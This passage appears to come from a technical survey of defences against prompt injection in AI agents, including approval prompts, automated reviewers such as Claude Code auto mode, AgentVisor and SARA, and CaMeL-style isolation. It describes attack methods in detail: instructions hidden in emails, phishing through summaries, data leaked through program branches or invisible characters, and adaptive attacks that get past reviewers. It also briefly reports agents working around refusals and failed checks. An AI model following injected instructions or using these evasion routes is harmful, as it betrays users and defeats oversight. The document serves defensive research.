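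Wang and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They conclude that companies should ask fewer and better questions, some of them before the agent starts. In the supplier example, the question about the delivery date is clearly worth asking. Asking whether the agent may search the inbox achieves almost nothing, since the user has just told it to read the emails. A prompt before the post falls in between, because the user has agreed to a post but has not seen the wording.

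### Follow-up turns and the number of prompts

If the agent can read without asking and approvals aren't remembered, the user gets one prompt during the supplier task, for the post in step 5. Suppose the user then asks the agent to shorten the post, add the delivery address and correct a name. If the agent edits the published message each time, the user gets three more prompts, each for a small change to text they have already approved. By the fourth prompt, they may no longer be checking whether the address is right.

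In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user who keeps a list of software tasks in Notion describes having to confirm every change ChatGPT makes to a task's status, estimate or link. The user approves all of them and asks for an option to allow a specific action, selected pages, or all such updates for the next 30 minutes. This is a single complaint, but it shows how a rule that is sensible for one write becomes a burden when an agent makes small writes all day.

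The simplest remedy is for the agent to revise the text in the chat window and write to the other application once. The user can then ask for any number of changes without having to approve each one, and the only confirmation shows the final wording. This doesn't weaken security, but it works less well for documents that several people are editing at the same time, because the agent's copy soon goes out of date.

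According to OpenAI's instructions for custom servers, selecting an app in ChatGPT applies to one message, not the whole conversation. The user can keep discussing what the app returned but must mention the app again if a follow-up needs new data or another action. Summaries and clarifying questions therefore need no further permission. If an injected instruction is meant to take effect in a later turn, the tool it needs may also be unavailable by then, although the user could well select that app again for another reason.

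Where repeated writes are unavoidable, the software can remember a narrower approval. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that sits between the agent and its tools. If an agent wants to email a brochure to a customer, ConLeash offers approvals limited to certain recipients and files, not just an "Always allow" for the whole email tool. It describes each call by four properties:

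φ = ⟨input scope, output destination, data sensitivity, effects⟩

ConLeash lets a call run without a prompt if a single earlier approval from the user covers it on all four properties. Otherwise, it asks the user again. The user can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

On the researchers' own benchmark of 984 recorded tasks, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without prompting the user and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond an approval. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts, and fifteen preferred ConLeash. They granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them. The study was small and is weak evidence of how people would behave after months of use, but the preference makes sense because ConLeash users don't have to choose between constant prompts and unlimited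 permission.

For the supplier task, such an approval could cover only posts in the team's channel. That would suit a user who posts there ten times a day, but it would also remove their only chance to notice false bank details. Anyone who narrows approvals to reduce prompts therefore has to decide whether a person still needs to check the wording, as they clearly do for payment details but may not for a delivery date.

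Another option, which Yan suggests for reversible actions, is a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterwards. This would suit changes to a task's status in Notion. It is less suitable for messages, since colleagues may read a post before the user deletes it.

Fewer prompts also make it more important that software interprets each answer correctly. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between a user refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a user declines to let the agent email the supplier, the agent may treat this as an obstacle and look for another way to send the same information, much as the agents in Ma and colleagues' experiments worked around a failed check. A refusal that applied to the purpose as well as the specific tool call would prevent this, but the software would have to recognise when a different call serves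 the same purpose.

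## Can another model decide which writes to allow?

An automated reviewer, usually a second model or a second instance of the same one, takes the user's place at the approval prompt. It examines a proposed tool call before software executes it, and can allow the call, block it or refer it to a person. In the supplier example, it would decide whether the user had asked for the post in step 5.

### What the reviewer reads

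Any reviewer needs to see the user's request and the proposed call with its arguments. It is less clear whether it should also read the supplier's emails. Reading them would let it compare the post with its source, but a line hidden in them that misled the agent might mislead the reviewer too.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the tool results because injections arrive in them, and the agent's own prose because a misled agent might argue that the user had already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer that also read the prose and the results was worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. A reviewer that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

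For the supplier task, such a reviewer could notice that the user asked for a date but the post contains bank details. It could not check a delivery address that the user wanted copied from the emails. Reading the emails wouldn't help much, since the supplier could have written a false address in them. The reviewer may also still read the supplier's words, because the agent may have copied them into the post.

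A reviewer of tool calls doesn't check what the agent tells the user. If the supplier gets the agent to offer only two delivery dates, both late, the user picks one, and the reviewer then finds a genuine instruction from the user that supports the post.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode sorts the coding agent's actions into three groups:

1. Built-in tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
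2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the developer can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. A post in a team's channel would belong here.

Auto mode ignores user rules that are broad enough to let almost any command through. Anthropic found that nearly half of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026.

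The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Its instructions tell it to judge what a command would really do, and to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
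|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped a request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

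When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decisions back to the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. A false alarm therefore usually delays the agent by only one retry. But a hijacked agent can retry too. If each attempt to leak data had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 16% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because similar attempts tend to fail for the same reason.

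A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them. If it finds an apparent injection, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place. An attacker then has to mislead the agent despite the warning and get it to propose a call the reviewer will accept.

The reviewer stopped 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands from Anthropic's study of paid testers, while the testers stopped 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

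The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

A stress test described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gave much worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied, among other things, how many objects a command would affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (19.8%). The published rates imply that 51 of the misses never reached the reviewer, because they fell into the groups that run without review. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the actions exceeding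 the agent's authority that it did check. This is a second-hand account of a deliberately difficult test, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, but the results depended heavily on which actions the software exempts from review.

### Why a survey found no such reviewers in April 2026

In the survey described in the previous section, Wang, Li and Tian found that none of 21 production systems used what they call intent anchoring. They define this as checking the agent's actions against the user's ordinary request, without asking the user for a separate security decision. Auto mode seems to fit this definition, and Anthropic refers to the user's messages as the "user-intent anchor".

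The sources differ mostly because of their dates. The survey lists Claude Code as a system that asks the user about each command, and cites documentation from 2025. According to Intelligibberish's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, auto mode came out on 24 March 2026, which was shortly before the survey's cut-off. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* describes it as a research preview.

How the categories are defined also matters, to a lesser extent. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, already used a model to judge outputs, but Wang and colleagues counted this as policy specification, which covers rules that people write in advance. Auto mode also comes with more than twenty written rules about what to block, so a strict reader might have put it there too.

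Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though sessions without a user present still started in manual mode. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable setting called Auto-review.

### Two research designs

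AgentVisor, the system Ying, Wang and colleagues built, also keeps retrieved text away from its reviewer. The reviewer gets the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned history with the name, arguments and a short result summary for each earlier call. It then asks three questions:

- **Suitability:** do the developer's instructions allow this tool?
- **Taint:** does the call serve the user's goal, or does it introduce a new one?
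- **Integrity:** do the arguments match the people, objects and limits that the user specified?

If the supplier's hidden line makes the agent email competitors' quotes, the call should fail the second check. If it makes the agent post in a different channel, the call should fail the third.

When a call fails review, the agent receives the reviewer's explanation of which rule the call broke and what the agent may still do, and it gets one chance to write a new call. The software executes this second call without another review. In the paper's formula, the agent writes the new call from only the request, the cleaned history and the reviewer's explanation. If its input still included the supplier's text, the lack of a second review would be a serious gap.

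Ying and colleagues report an average utility loss of 1.45% and an attack success rate of 0.65%. Reviewing cut the success rate of the "important" message on AgentDojo from 45.1% to 0.69%, while utility without attack stayed at 85.0%. The agent was much more useful when it could correct a call, completing 66.7% of users' tasks under indirect attack, compared with 13.3% when the reviewer could only block. Reviewing increased the average time per task from 6.45 to 9.10 seconds without an attack, and from 6.58 to 11.25 seconds with one.

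SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, starts from the fact that an agent often has to act on what it reads. It therefore separates what induced an action from what authorises it:

1. A model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, the operations, their scope and any values the user gave.
2. A separate model instance reads each tool result in isolation and decides whether the text alone would prompt a tool call. It doesn't judge whether the text is malicious. If the answer is yes, SARA records the suggested action and its arguments for the rest of the task.
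3. From then on, SARA reviews every call that has outside effects, and some searches and reads.
4. A value that first appeared in a suggested action cannot gain authority by turning up again in a later result. The user must have supplied or authorised it.

A reviewed call c runs only if it has all three kinds of support:

Allowed(c) = Goal(c) ∧ Chain(c) ∧ Arguments(c)

The goal must fall within the contract. The chain condition requires that anything the call depends on came from earlier steps that were authorised and succeeded. Each argument must come from the user, such a step or a safe default.

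Suppose the supplier's hidden line gives an address to send the competitors' quotes to, and the agent later finds the same address in the user's contacts. A simpler reviewer might accept the address because it came from a legitimate search. SARA would still reject it, because untrusted text, not the user, had suggested it as a recipient.

With GPT-4o mini, SARA reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 15.79% to 0.06%. On AgentDyn, where tasks depend more on information found along the way, the rate fell from 16.07% to 0.17%. Without an attack, utility fell by 5.8 percentage points on AgentDojo and 9.0 on AgentDyn. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rates fell from above 30% to about 0.6%, and the loss of utility reached 11.8 points on AgentDyn. SARA also roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process on GPT-4o mini's attack tasks.

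*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also tests SARA with parts removed. Without the record of suggested actions, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose to 3.37%. When SARA could not reject a call because of its arguments, the rate rose to 2.49%, while utility without attack improved from 66.7% to 69.2%. Removing the record of successful steps did not raise the attack success rate, but utility under attack fell from 63.4% to 53.5% because SARA could no longer recognise legitimate values that the agent had looked up.

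SARA clears its records when a task ends. If the user then sends a new request in the same conversation, the supplier's emails may still be in the agent's context, but SARA no longer has a record of what they suggested.

### When attacks are rare

A reviewing model with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms if nearly all writes are harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents in a company make 10,000 writes, 10 of them malicious. If the model catches 90% of malicious writes and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, it will stop 9 malicious writes and about 100 harmless ones.

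It catches nine attacks and misses one. It also stops 1% of the 9,990 harmless writes, or about 100. The share of alarms that are real is:

9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8.3%

About eleven in twelve alarms are false. Each variation below changes one error rate. The last two use the false-alarm rates Anthropic measured for both stages of its reviewer together and for the first stage alone.

| Reviewer | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
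|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly stops 1% | 1 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly stops 1% | 0 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly stops 0.4% | 1 | 40 | 18.4% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly stops 8.5% | 1 | 849 | 1.0% |

Catching every attack would barely change the share of alarms that are real, while cutting false alarms would more than double it. This helps explain why Anthropic added a second stage even though it misses more attacks. If only one write in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than 1% of the first reviewer's alarms would be real. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since a reviewer that allowed everything would be right 99.9% of the time if one write in 1,000 were malicious.

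The effect of an alarm depends on whether the software blocks the write or asks the user. If it blocks the write, all nine detected attacks fail, but so do about 100 legitimate writes unless the agent finds another way. If it asks the user, the legitimate writes can go ahead, but the user may also approve the attacks. A user who refused unrequested actions as often as Yan's participants (about 60% of the time) would stop about five of the nine attacks, while one who refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers (13.6%) would stop about one.

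### Can an attacker deceive the reviewer?

The main objection to automated review is still that the reviewer is also a model, and Wang and colleagues argue that a more capable reviewer wouldn't solve the problem. Hiding untrusted text from the reviewer blocks the most direct attack, but an attacker can also look for an action that seems authorised. The reviewer might, for example, allow the phishing link disguised as a delivery tracking page.

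In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to a range of published defences and broke most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for many. Their results are a reason to doubt the very low figures for newer systems.

Ying and colleagues include a small adaptive test, in which injected text tells the defence to skip its security check. None of these attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 86.85% of users' tasks. With a reviewer that lacked AgentVisor's isolation, it completed only 53.95%, because that reviewer also blocked legitimate work. This is good evidence for hiding the text, but the attackers did not revise their wording after each failure, and the paper leaves out automatically optimised attacks. SARA's main results are based on four fixed wordings.

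Anthropic's reviewer has had more outside testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a project is public. On attacks Apollo had not shared, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement evidently carried over to new attacks, but Apollo had not designed them against the improved version.

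The 720 failed injection attempts mentioned earlier are weaker evidence about the reviewer than they seem. Trajectory Labs, which made them, had tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newer models with permission checks switched off, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. In the same test, the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

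Reviewers did much worse when the attacker adapted. Rehberger's attack on auto mode worked in most of his few attempts, and attacks that a program kept refining still succeeded against ToolFence 29.4% of the time. None of the newer tests shows a reviewer withstanding an attacker who can study it and keep trying.

### Leaving fewer decisions to people

Defenders of automated review can reply that a reviewer that can be beaten is still useful if it reduces the number of decisions people make, so that they can pay attention to the rest. Wang and colleagues accept this role for models, as long as a person remains the final authority. They cite AutoPermissions, a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and suggest that models could draft permissions for users to edit.

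The illustrative numbers support this up to a point. With the first reviewer, the user gets about 109 prompts instead of 10,000. A user who saw every write would stop an average of 0.5 attacks out of ten at the 5% refusal rate that Anthropic measured late in long sessions. With the reviewer's help, the same user would stop between one and five at the refusal rates used above. Those rates come from different studies, but an improvement is plausible because people read a few prompts more carefully than thousands.

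If the software asks the user only about calls the reviewer flags, the user never sees the attack that the reviewer allows, so even a perfectly attentive person can stop at most nine of the ten attacks. Requiring a person to approve every payment or message to outsiders, whatever the reviewer decides, would close this gap for the most harmful writes and add relatively few prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It describes auto mode as an improvement for users who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but concedes that it may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

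## Can the agent be built so that untrusted content cannot choose what it writes?

An automated reviewer has to recognise a bad tool call to stop it. A developer can avoid relying on this by having one model read the supplier's emails and a separate model, which never sees them, choose the tool calls. The supplier may still fool the first model, but that model has no tools.

Such an agent would follow the principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that untrusted input must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its environment. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with today's kind of language model, even with better training and detection, and they note that computer vision researchers still haven't solved the problem of deliberately misleading images after more than a decade of work. They therefore restrict what the agent can do and ask how much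 useful work it can still perform. The first five of their six designs differ in how tightly they restrict the agent, and the sixth addresses a different source of attack.

### Choosing the actions before reading anything

The action-selector is the most restrictive design. The model reads the user's request and picks from a list of actions that the developer wrote in advance, and it may fill in a few blanks. Software carries out the action and the model never sees the result, so instructions hidden in retrieved text can't affect it. A shop's customer-service agent might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the page for changing a password.

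For the supplier task, an action-selector could open the email thread on the user's screen. It couldn't summarise the thread, ask about the dates in it or search again if it had found the wrong emails, because each of these requires seeing a result. The user would read the supplier's emails directly, with the same risk of being misled as someone without an agent.

In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content, and software holds it to that list. The model can use the results of earlier calls to fill in the arguments of later ones, but it cannot add calls to the list. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) also recommends limiting the tools available at each step. If a plan calculates a total and then emails it, the agent should have no email tool while it is calculating.

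The plan for the supplier task would be to read the thread, summarise it, ask for a date and post the answer. The supplier can't add a step that forwards his competitors' quotes, but he can still influence the summary, the question and the wording of the post, because a model that has read his emails writes all three.

An attacker may be able to do more if the planned tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, because both steps fit the plan.

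A fixed plan also makes it harder for the agent to adapt. If the first search returns forty emails, the agent can't narrow the results unless the plan already includes a second search. Del Rosario and colleagues note that this rigidity helps security but is a defect when the plan is wrong and the agent can't revise it. They discuss letting the planner write a new plan after a failure. Replanning would undo the protection if the planner read the supplier's emails to find out what went wrong. It would be safer to give the planner only the step that failed and an error code from the chat service.

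### Letting a model without tools do the reading

In the map-reduce design, a separate model instance reads each document and returns a result in a restricted format, such as a number or a yes or no. A second stage combines the results using either ordinary code or a model with tools. If it uses a model with tools, software must first check that the results are in a format that cannot carry instructions.

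Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and send them to the accounting department. A separate model instance reads each file and answers whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to classify it as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same by submitting a fake invoice. The file can't make the agent open other files or email a stranger, as long as the model that sends the email doesn't read the files.

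This design would suit a user who wants to compare several suppliers. Each isolated model would return a price and a list of delivery dates, so a supplier could lie about its own offer but not hide a rival's. The summary would contain only the fields that someone chose beforehand, so if one email warned of a strike at the port, the user would not hear about it.

The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and can use tools. When it needs something from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model, which can read the text but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can put that name in an email, and the software replaces it with the text when it sends the email.

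This kind of agent can still give the user a summary, because the quarantined model writes it and the software displays it. But the planner hasn't read the summary, so it can't notice that the supplier gave two different prices or ask which one applies. It can have the quarantined model shorten a draft, but it can't judge whether the new version is better.

Code-then-execute extends this by having the planner write a program, which may include loops, conditions and calls to a quarantined model. A program can handle more situations than a simple list, but the planner still has to provide for them before the program reads anything.

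Context minimisation protects against instructions in the user's own prompt, which may come from a malicious user or from text that an honest user pasted in. For instance, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and software then deletes the customer's message before the model writes an answer from the results. Deleting the message makes follow-up turns worse, because the answer can't use anything the query left out. Context minimisation does little against the supplier, whose text arrives in the results.

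| Design | What the model choosing the actions reads | What the supplier can still alter | Summarising | Clarifying | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The request | Nothing beyond his own emails | No | No | No |
| Plan-then-execute | The request, until it has fixed the plan | Text and arguments in planned calls | Yes | Questions in the plan | Drafts, but no extra searches |
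| Map-reduce | The request and results in a restricted format | The result for his own document | Chosen fields only | About those fields | By choosing other fields |
| Dual model | The request and the names of variables | The contents of those variables | Yes | Without seeing the text | Drafts, without judging them |
| Code-then-execute | The request | The contents of variables, and which branch runs | Yes | Questions in the program | Within the program's loops and branches |
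| Context minimisation | The request, which software then deletes | The answer | Yes, without the original question | Poorly | Poorly |

### Why a database agent loses more than an email assistant

How much these designs limit an agent depends on how often it needs to read a result before deciding what to do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present a case study of an agent that answers questions about a company's data, such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. The agent writes a database query, reads the result, and keeps adding or changing queries until it considers the answer good enough.

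Since other people may have written text into the database, the secure version lets only generated code process the data. The agent can still write a query, analyse the result and draw a chart, but it can no longer judge whether the data are sufficient to answer the question. If the query returned nothing for one of the products, the agent could chart the other product against an empty column. Letting the model check the result would restore this ability, but it could also expose the model to injected text.

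An email assistant loses little in their assessment, because the choice and order of its actions seldom depend on what the messages contain. If a user asks it to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the plan is to find those people and send each a message. The plan can use a loop, so the number of people needn't be known in advance. The supplier task is just as predictable, since the user listed its steps in the request.

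Some common requests don't fit this approach. In an example that Shi and colleagues used for Progent, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The agent can't plan this without reading the email. A request to "reply with the information the sender is asking for" is easier to plan, because the steps are always to read the email, search the inbox and send a reply. But the sender decides what the agent searches for, so an attacker can ask for more than the user would want to share, and the plan already includes sending it to the attacker.

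### The supplier task as a program

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system that writes a program first. Its planner writes the program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress on prompt injection in two and a half years, and that CaMeL was an exception.

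For the supplier task, the program might look like this, with simplified names:

```python
thread = search_email(sender="supplier@example.com")

summary = quarantined("Summarise the proposal.", thread, str)
show_user(summary)

offers = quarantined("List the delivery dates offered.", thread, list[date])
chosen = ask_user("Which date do you want?", offers, date)

post_message(channel="team", text=f"Agreed delivery date: {chosen}")
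```

The planner writes all of this from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It never sees the supplier's emails.

1. The interpreter runs the search and stores the emails in `thread`. To the planner, `thread` is only a name that it can pass to other functions.
2. The quarantined model reads the emails and writes a summary. The type `str` allows any text, so a hidden line could make the summary false.
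3. The quarantined model reads the emails again and returns the dates. The interpreter accepts only a list of dates, so an instruction to forward the quotes would not fit.
4. The user sees those dates and names one. The supplier may have influenced which dates the user saw, but the value of `chosen` comes from the user.
5. The interpreter inserts the date into the post and sends it to the channel that the planner wrote into the program.

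No injection can add a line to this program. If the quarantined model follows the supplier's instruction to send him the competitors' quotes, it can only write text, because it has no tool that sends anything.

The program controls which calls run, but someone could still manipulate the data that goes into them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that CaMeL therefore attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that looks at the arguments and their tags and either allows or refuses the call. A policy for the chat channel could be:

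```python
def may_post(channel, text):
    if not channel.sources <= {"user", "planner"}:
        return deny("the channel came from untrusted content")
    if not members(channel) <= text.readers:
        return deny("someone in the channel may not read this")
    return allow()
```

The sign `<=` means that everything in the left set must also be in the right set. The first check passes because the planner took the channel's name from the user's request. If the program had instead used the quarantined model to find which channel the supplier mentioned, the interpreter would have treated the name as coming from the emails and blocked the post.

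A value keeps its untrusted tag even when the quarantined model extracts it correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which expresses CaMeL in a small formal programming language, describes a case where the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email that also contains an injection. The agent sends the correct message, and the injection cannot change its subject or body. But the address is still marked as untrusted because it came from the email, so a policy that refuses untrusted recipients would have blocked this legitimate message.

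The second check can also block posts that the user explicitly requested. If the user wanted the post to quote the supplier's email, everyone in the channel would need permission to read that email. If the company gave that permission only to people on the original thread, the check would block the post. Someone has to write these policies for each tool and decide which of these posts to allow.

### Checking the program before it runs

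CaMeL checks a call against its policy only when the program reaches that call. By then the agent may have done much of the work, and the user may already have answered a question. A policy that applies to one call at a time also can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every support ticket it opens.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the program before the interpreter runs any of it. It converts the program into a finite map of the steps the program could take, then uses a tool called a model checker to examine every path through the map. For the supplier task, a company could require that the program never reach `post_message` before the user has answered `ask_user`. A rule for payments might forbid any path on which the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted content.

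If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns it as an example. The planner gets a description of the problem in ordinary language and can rewrite the program. This restores some of the ability to recover from mistakes without showing the planner anything an outsider wrote, since no tool has run yet. The check assumes that loops could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs. The contents of variables are unknown at this stage, so CaMeL still has to check them when the program runs.

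### How much CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier AgentDojo evaluations, CaMeL was much more secure than filtering the agent's tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after that text, with a comparatively modest loss of utility.

A later test suggests that CaMeL has greater drawbacks, at least with small models. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on three of AgentDojo's settings, using both fixed attacks and attacks that the benchmark generates. The first row shows the results for GPT-4o mini without a defence.

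| Model | Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under fixed attacks | Success of fixed attacks | Success of generated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 66.7% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | CaMeL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | CaMeL | 52.6% | 45.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 28.1% | 30.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | CaMeL | 38.6% | 35.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
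| Claude Haiku 4.5 | CaMeL | 40.4% | 42.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, and generated attacks did no better than fixed ones. ToolFence did much worse once an attacking program could refine its text, although it was tested on a different benchmark. An attacker gains little by rewording an email if the planner never reads it.

GPT-4o mini completed 66.7% of tasks without a defence but only 26.3% with CaMeL. GPT-5.4 mini completed twice as many with CaMeL as GPT-4o mini did, probably because the planner has to write a working program for the whole task before it has seen any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect this loss of utility to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, so a current flagship model would probably do better than any in the table. For companies that want to run a small model, *CapLite* (2026) proposes a defence in which the model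 doesn't have to write security rules or programs of this kind.

CaMeL is also slow. In their evaluation of ToolFence, Li and colleagues found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only add a filter or change the prompt. For each task, the planner may have to write a program, rewrite it after errors and call the quarantined model several times. In the supplier program, the quarantined model reads the same thread twice.

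### When one agent gives instructions to another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. One might search email, another might post in chat, and a third might coordinate them. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this arrangement can be insecure even if every agent runs CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent retrieves the applicants' details, which contain an instruction to email everything to an outside address. The first two agents behave correctly because their planners never see the retrieved text. The coordinating agent then puts the summary into a request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats that request as its user's instruction, so its planner reads the whole text, including the injection. The planner then writes a program that sends the Slack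 message and also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. They show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask the agents to do, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the receiving planner gets only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two is tiny, probably because few of the benchmark's attacks target the boundary between agents. Multi-CaMeL also reduced utility, though only modestly for the strongest models.

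If the supplier task used separate agents for mail and chat, the coordinator would have to pass on the date as data. If it instead sent "Post this summary in the team's channel", followed by the summary, the supplier could instruct the chat agent through the summary.

### The right plan with the wrong text

A program can run exactly as the planner wrote it and still send a harmful message. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put a phishing message into that email without changing any of the program's steps.

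The supplier program limits this by posting only a date. A date within the next year has only 365 possible values, so the supplier cannot use it to post false bank details. If the user had asked the agent to post the summary instead, the supplier could have put false bank details in it, and the policy above would have permitted the post as long as the team was allowed to read the email. The policy could prevent this by requiring that the text not depend on the emails at all, but then the agent could never post a summary of them.

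Private data can leak the same way if the quarantined model has access to it. Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that a quarantined model drafting a reply can use invisible characters to hide sensitive information in it, or include new injections aimed at the user's colleagues. The planner would not detect either, because it handles the draft only by name.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) mathematically analyses an agent that reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, has a quarantined model write a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. Without tags, the quarantined model can quote the notes in its reply. With CaMeL-style tags, the reply counts as private because private notes went into it, so the software refuses to send it. This stops the leak, but it also blocks a reply that reveals nothing about the notes. An attacker who can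 see the refused message, for instance in an error report, can still learn about the notes.

A developer can often avoid this dilemma by giving the quarantined model less to read. In the supplier program, that model receives only the supplier's thread, so it couldn't reveal a competitor's quote even if it followed every instruction in the emails.

### How a branch can leak data

CaMeL stops untrusted data from adding steps to a program, but the data may still determine which of the existing steps run. This can leak information even if every message the program could send is harmless.

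Suppose the agent also sends the supplier a short acknowledgement. The planner gives the quarantined model both the supplier's email and the competitors' quotes, thinking that the quotes might help it judge how urgent the matter is:

```python
urgent = quarantined("Is this email urgent?", [thread, quotes], bool)

if urgent:
    send_email(supplier, "We will reply today.")
else:
    send_email(supplier, "We will reply next week.")
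```

Neither sentence contains anything private. The planner wrote both, so a policy that checks the tags on the text would allow them. But the supplier could use his email to tell the quarantined model to answer "yes" if any competitor quoted less than €10,000. The sentence he receives would then show him whether one had.

Each run reveals only the answer to one yes-or-no question. But if the user runs the program on every new email, the supplier can ask about a different price each time. Ten answers are enough to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 price levels.

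Dongol proves that an agent with this structure leaks. His proof uses a comparison with a reference agent that runs the same program under the same checks but never obeys untrusted content. Two secrets count as distinguishable if the attacker can send the same emails in both cases and observe different messages. The agent is relatively secure if:

{pairs of secrets distinguishable with injection} ⊆ {pairs distinguishable from the reference agent}

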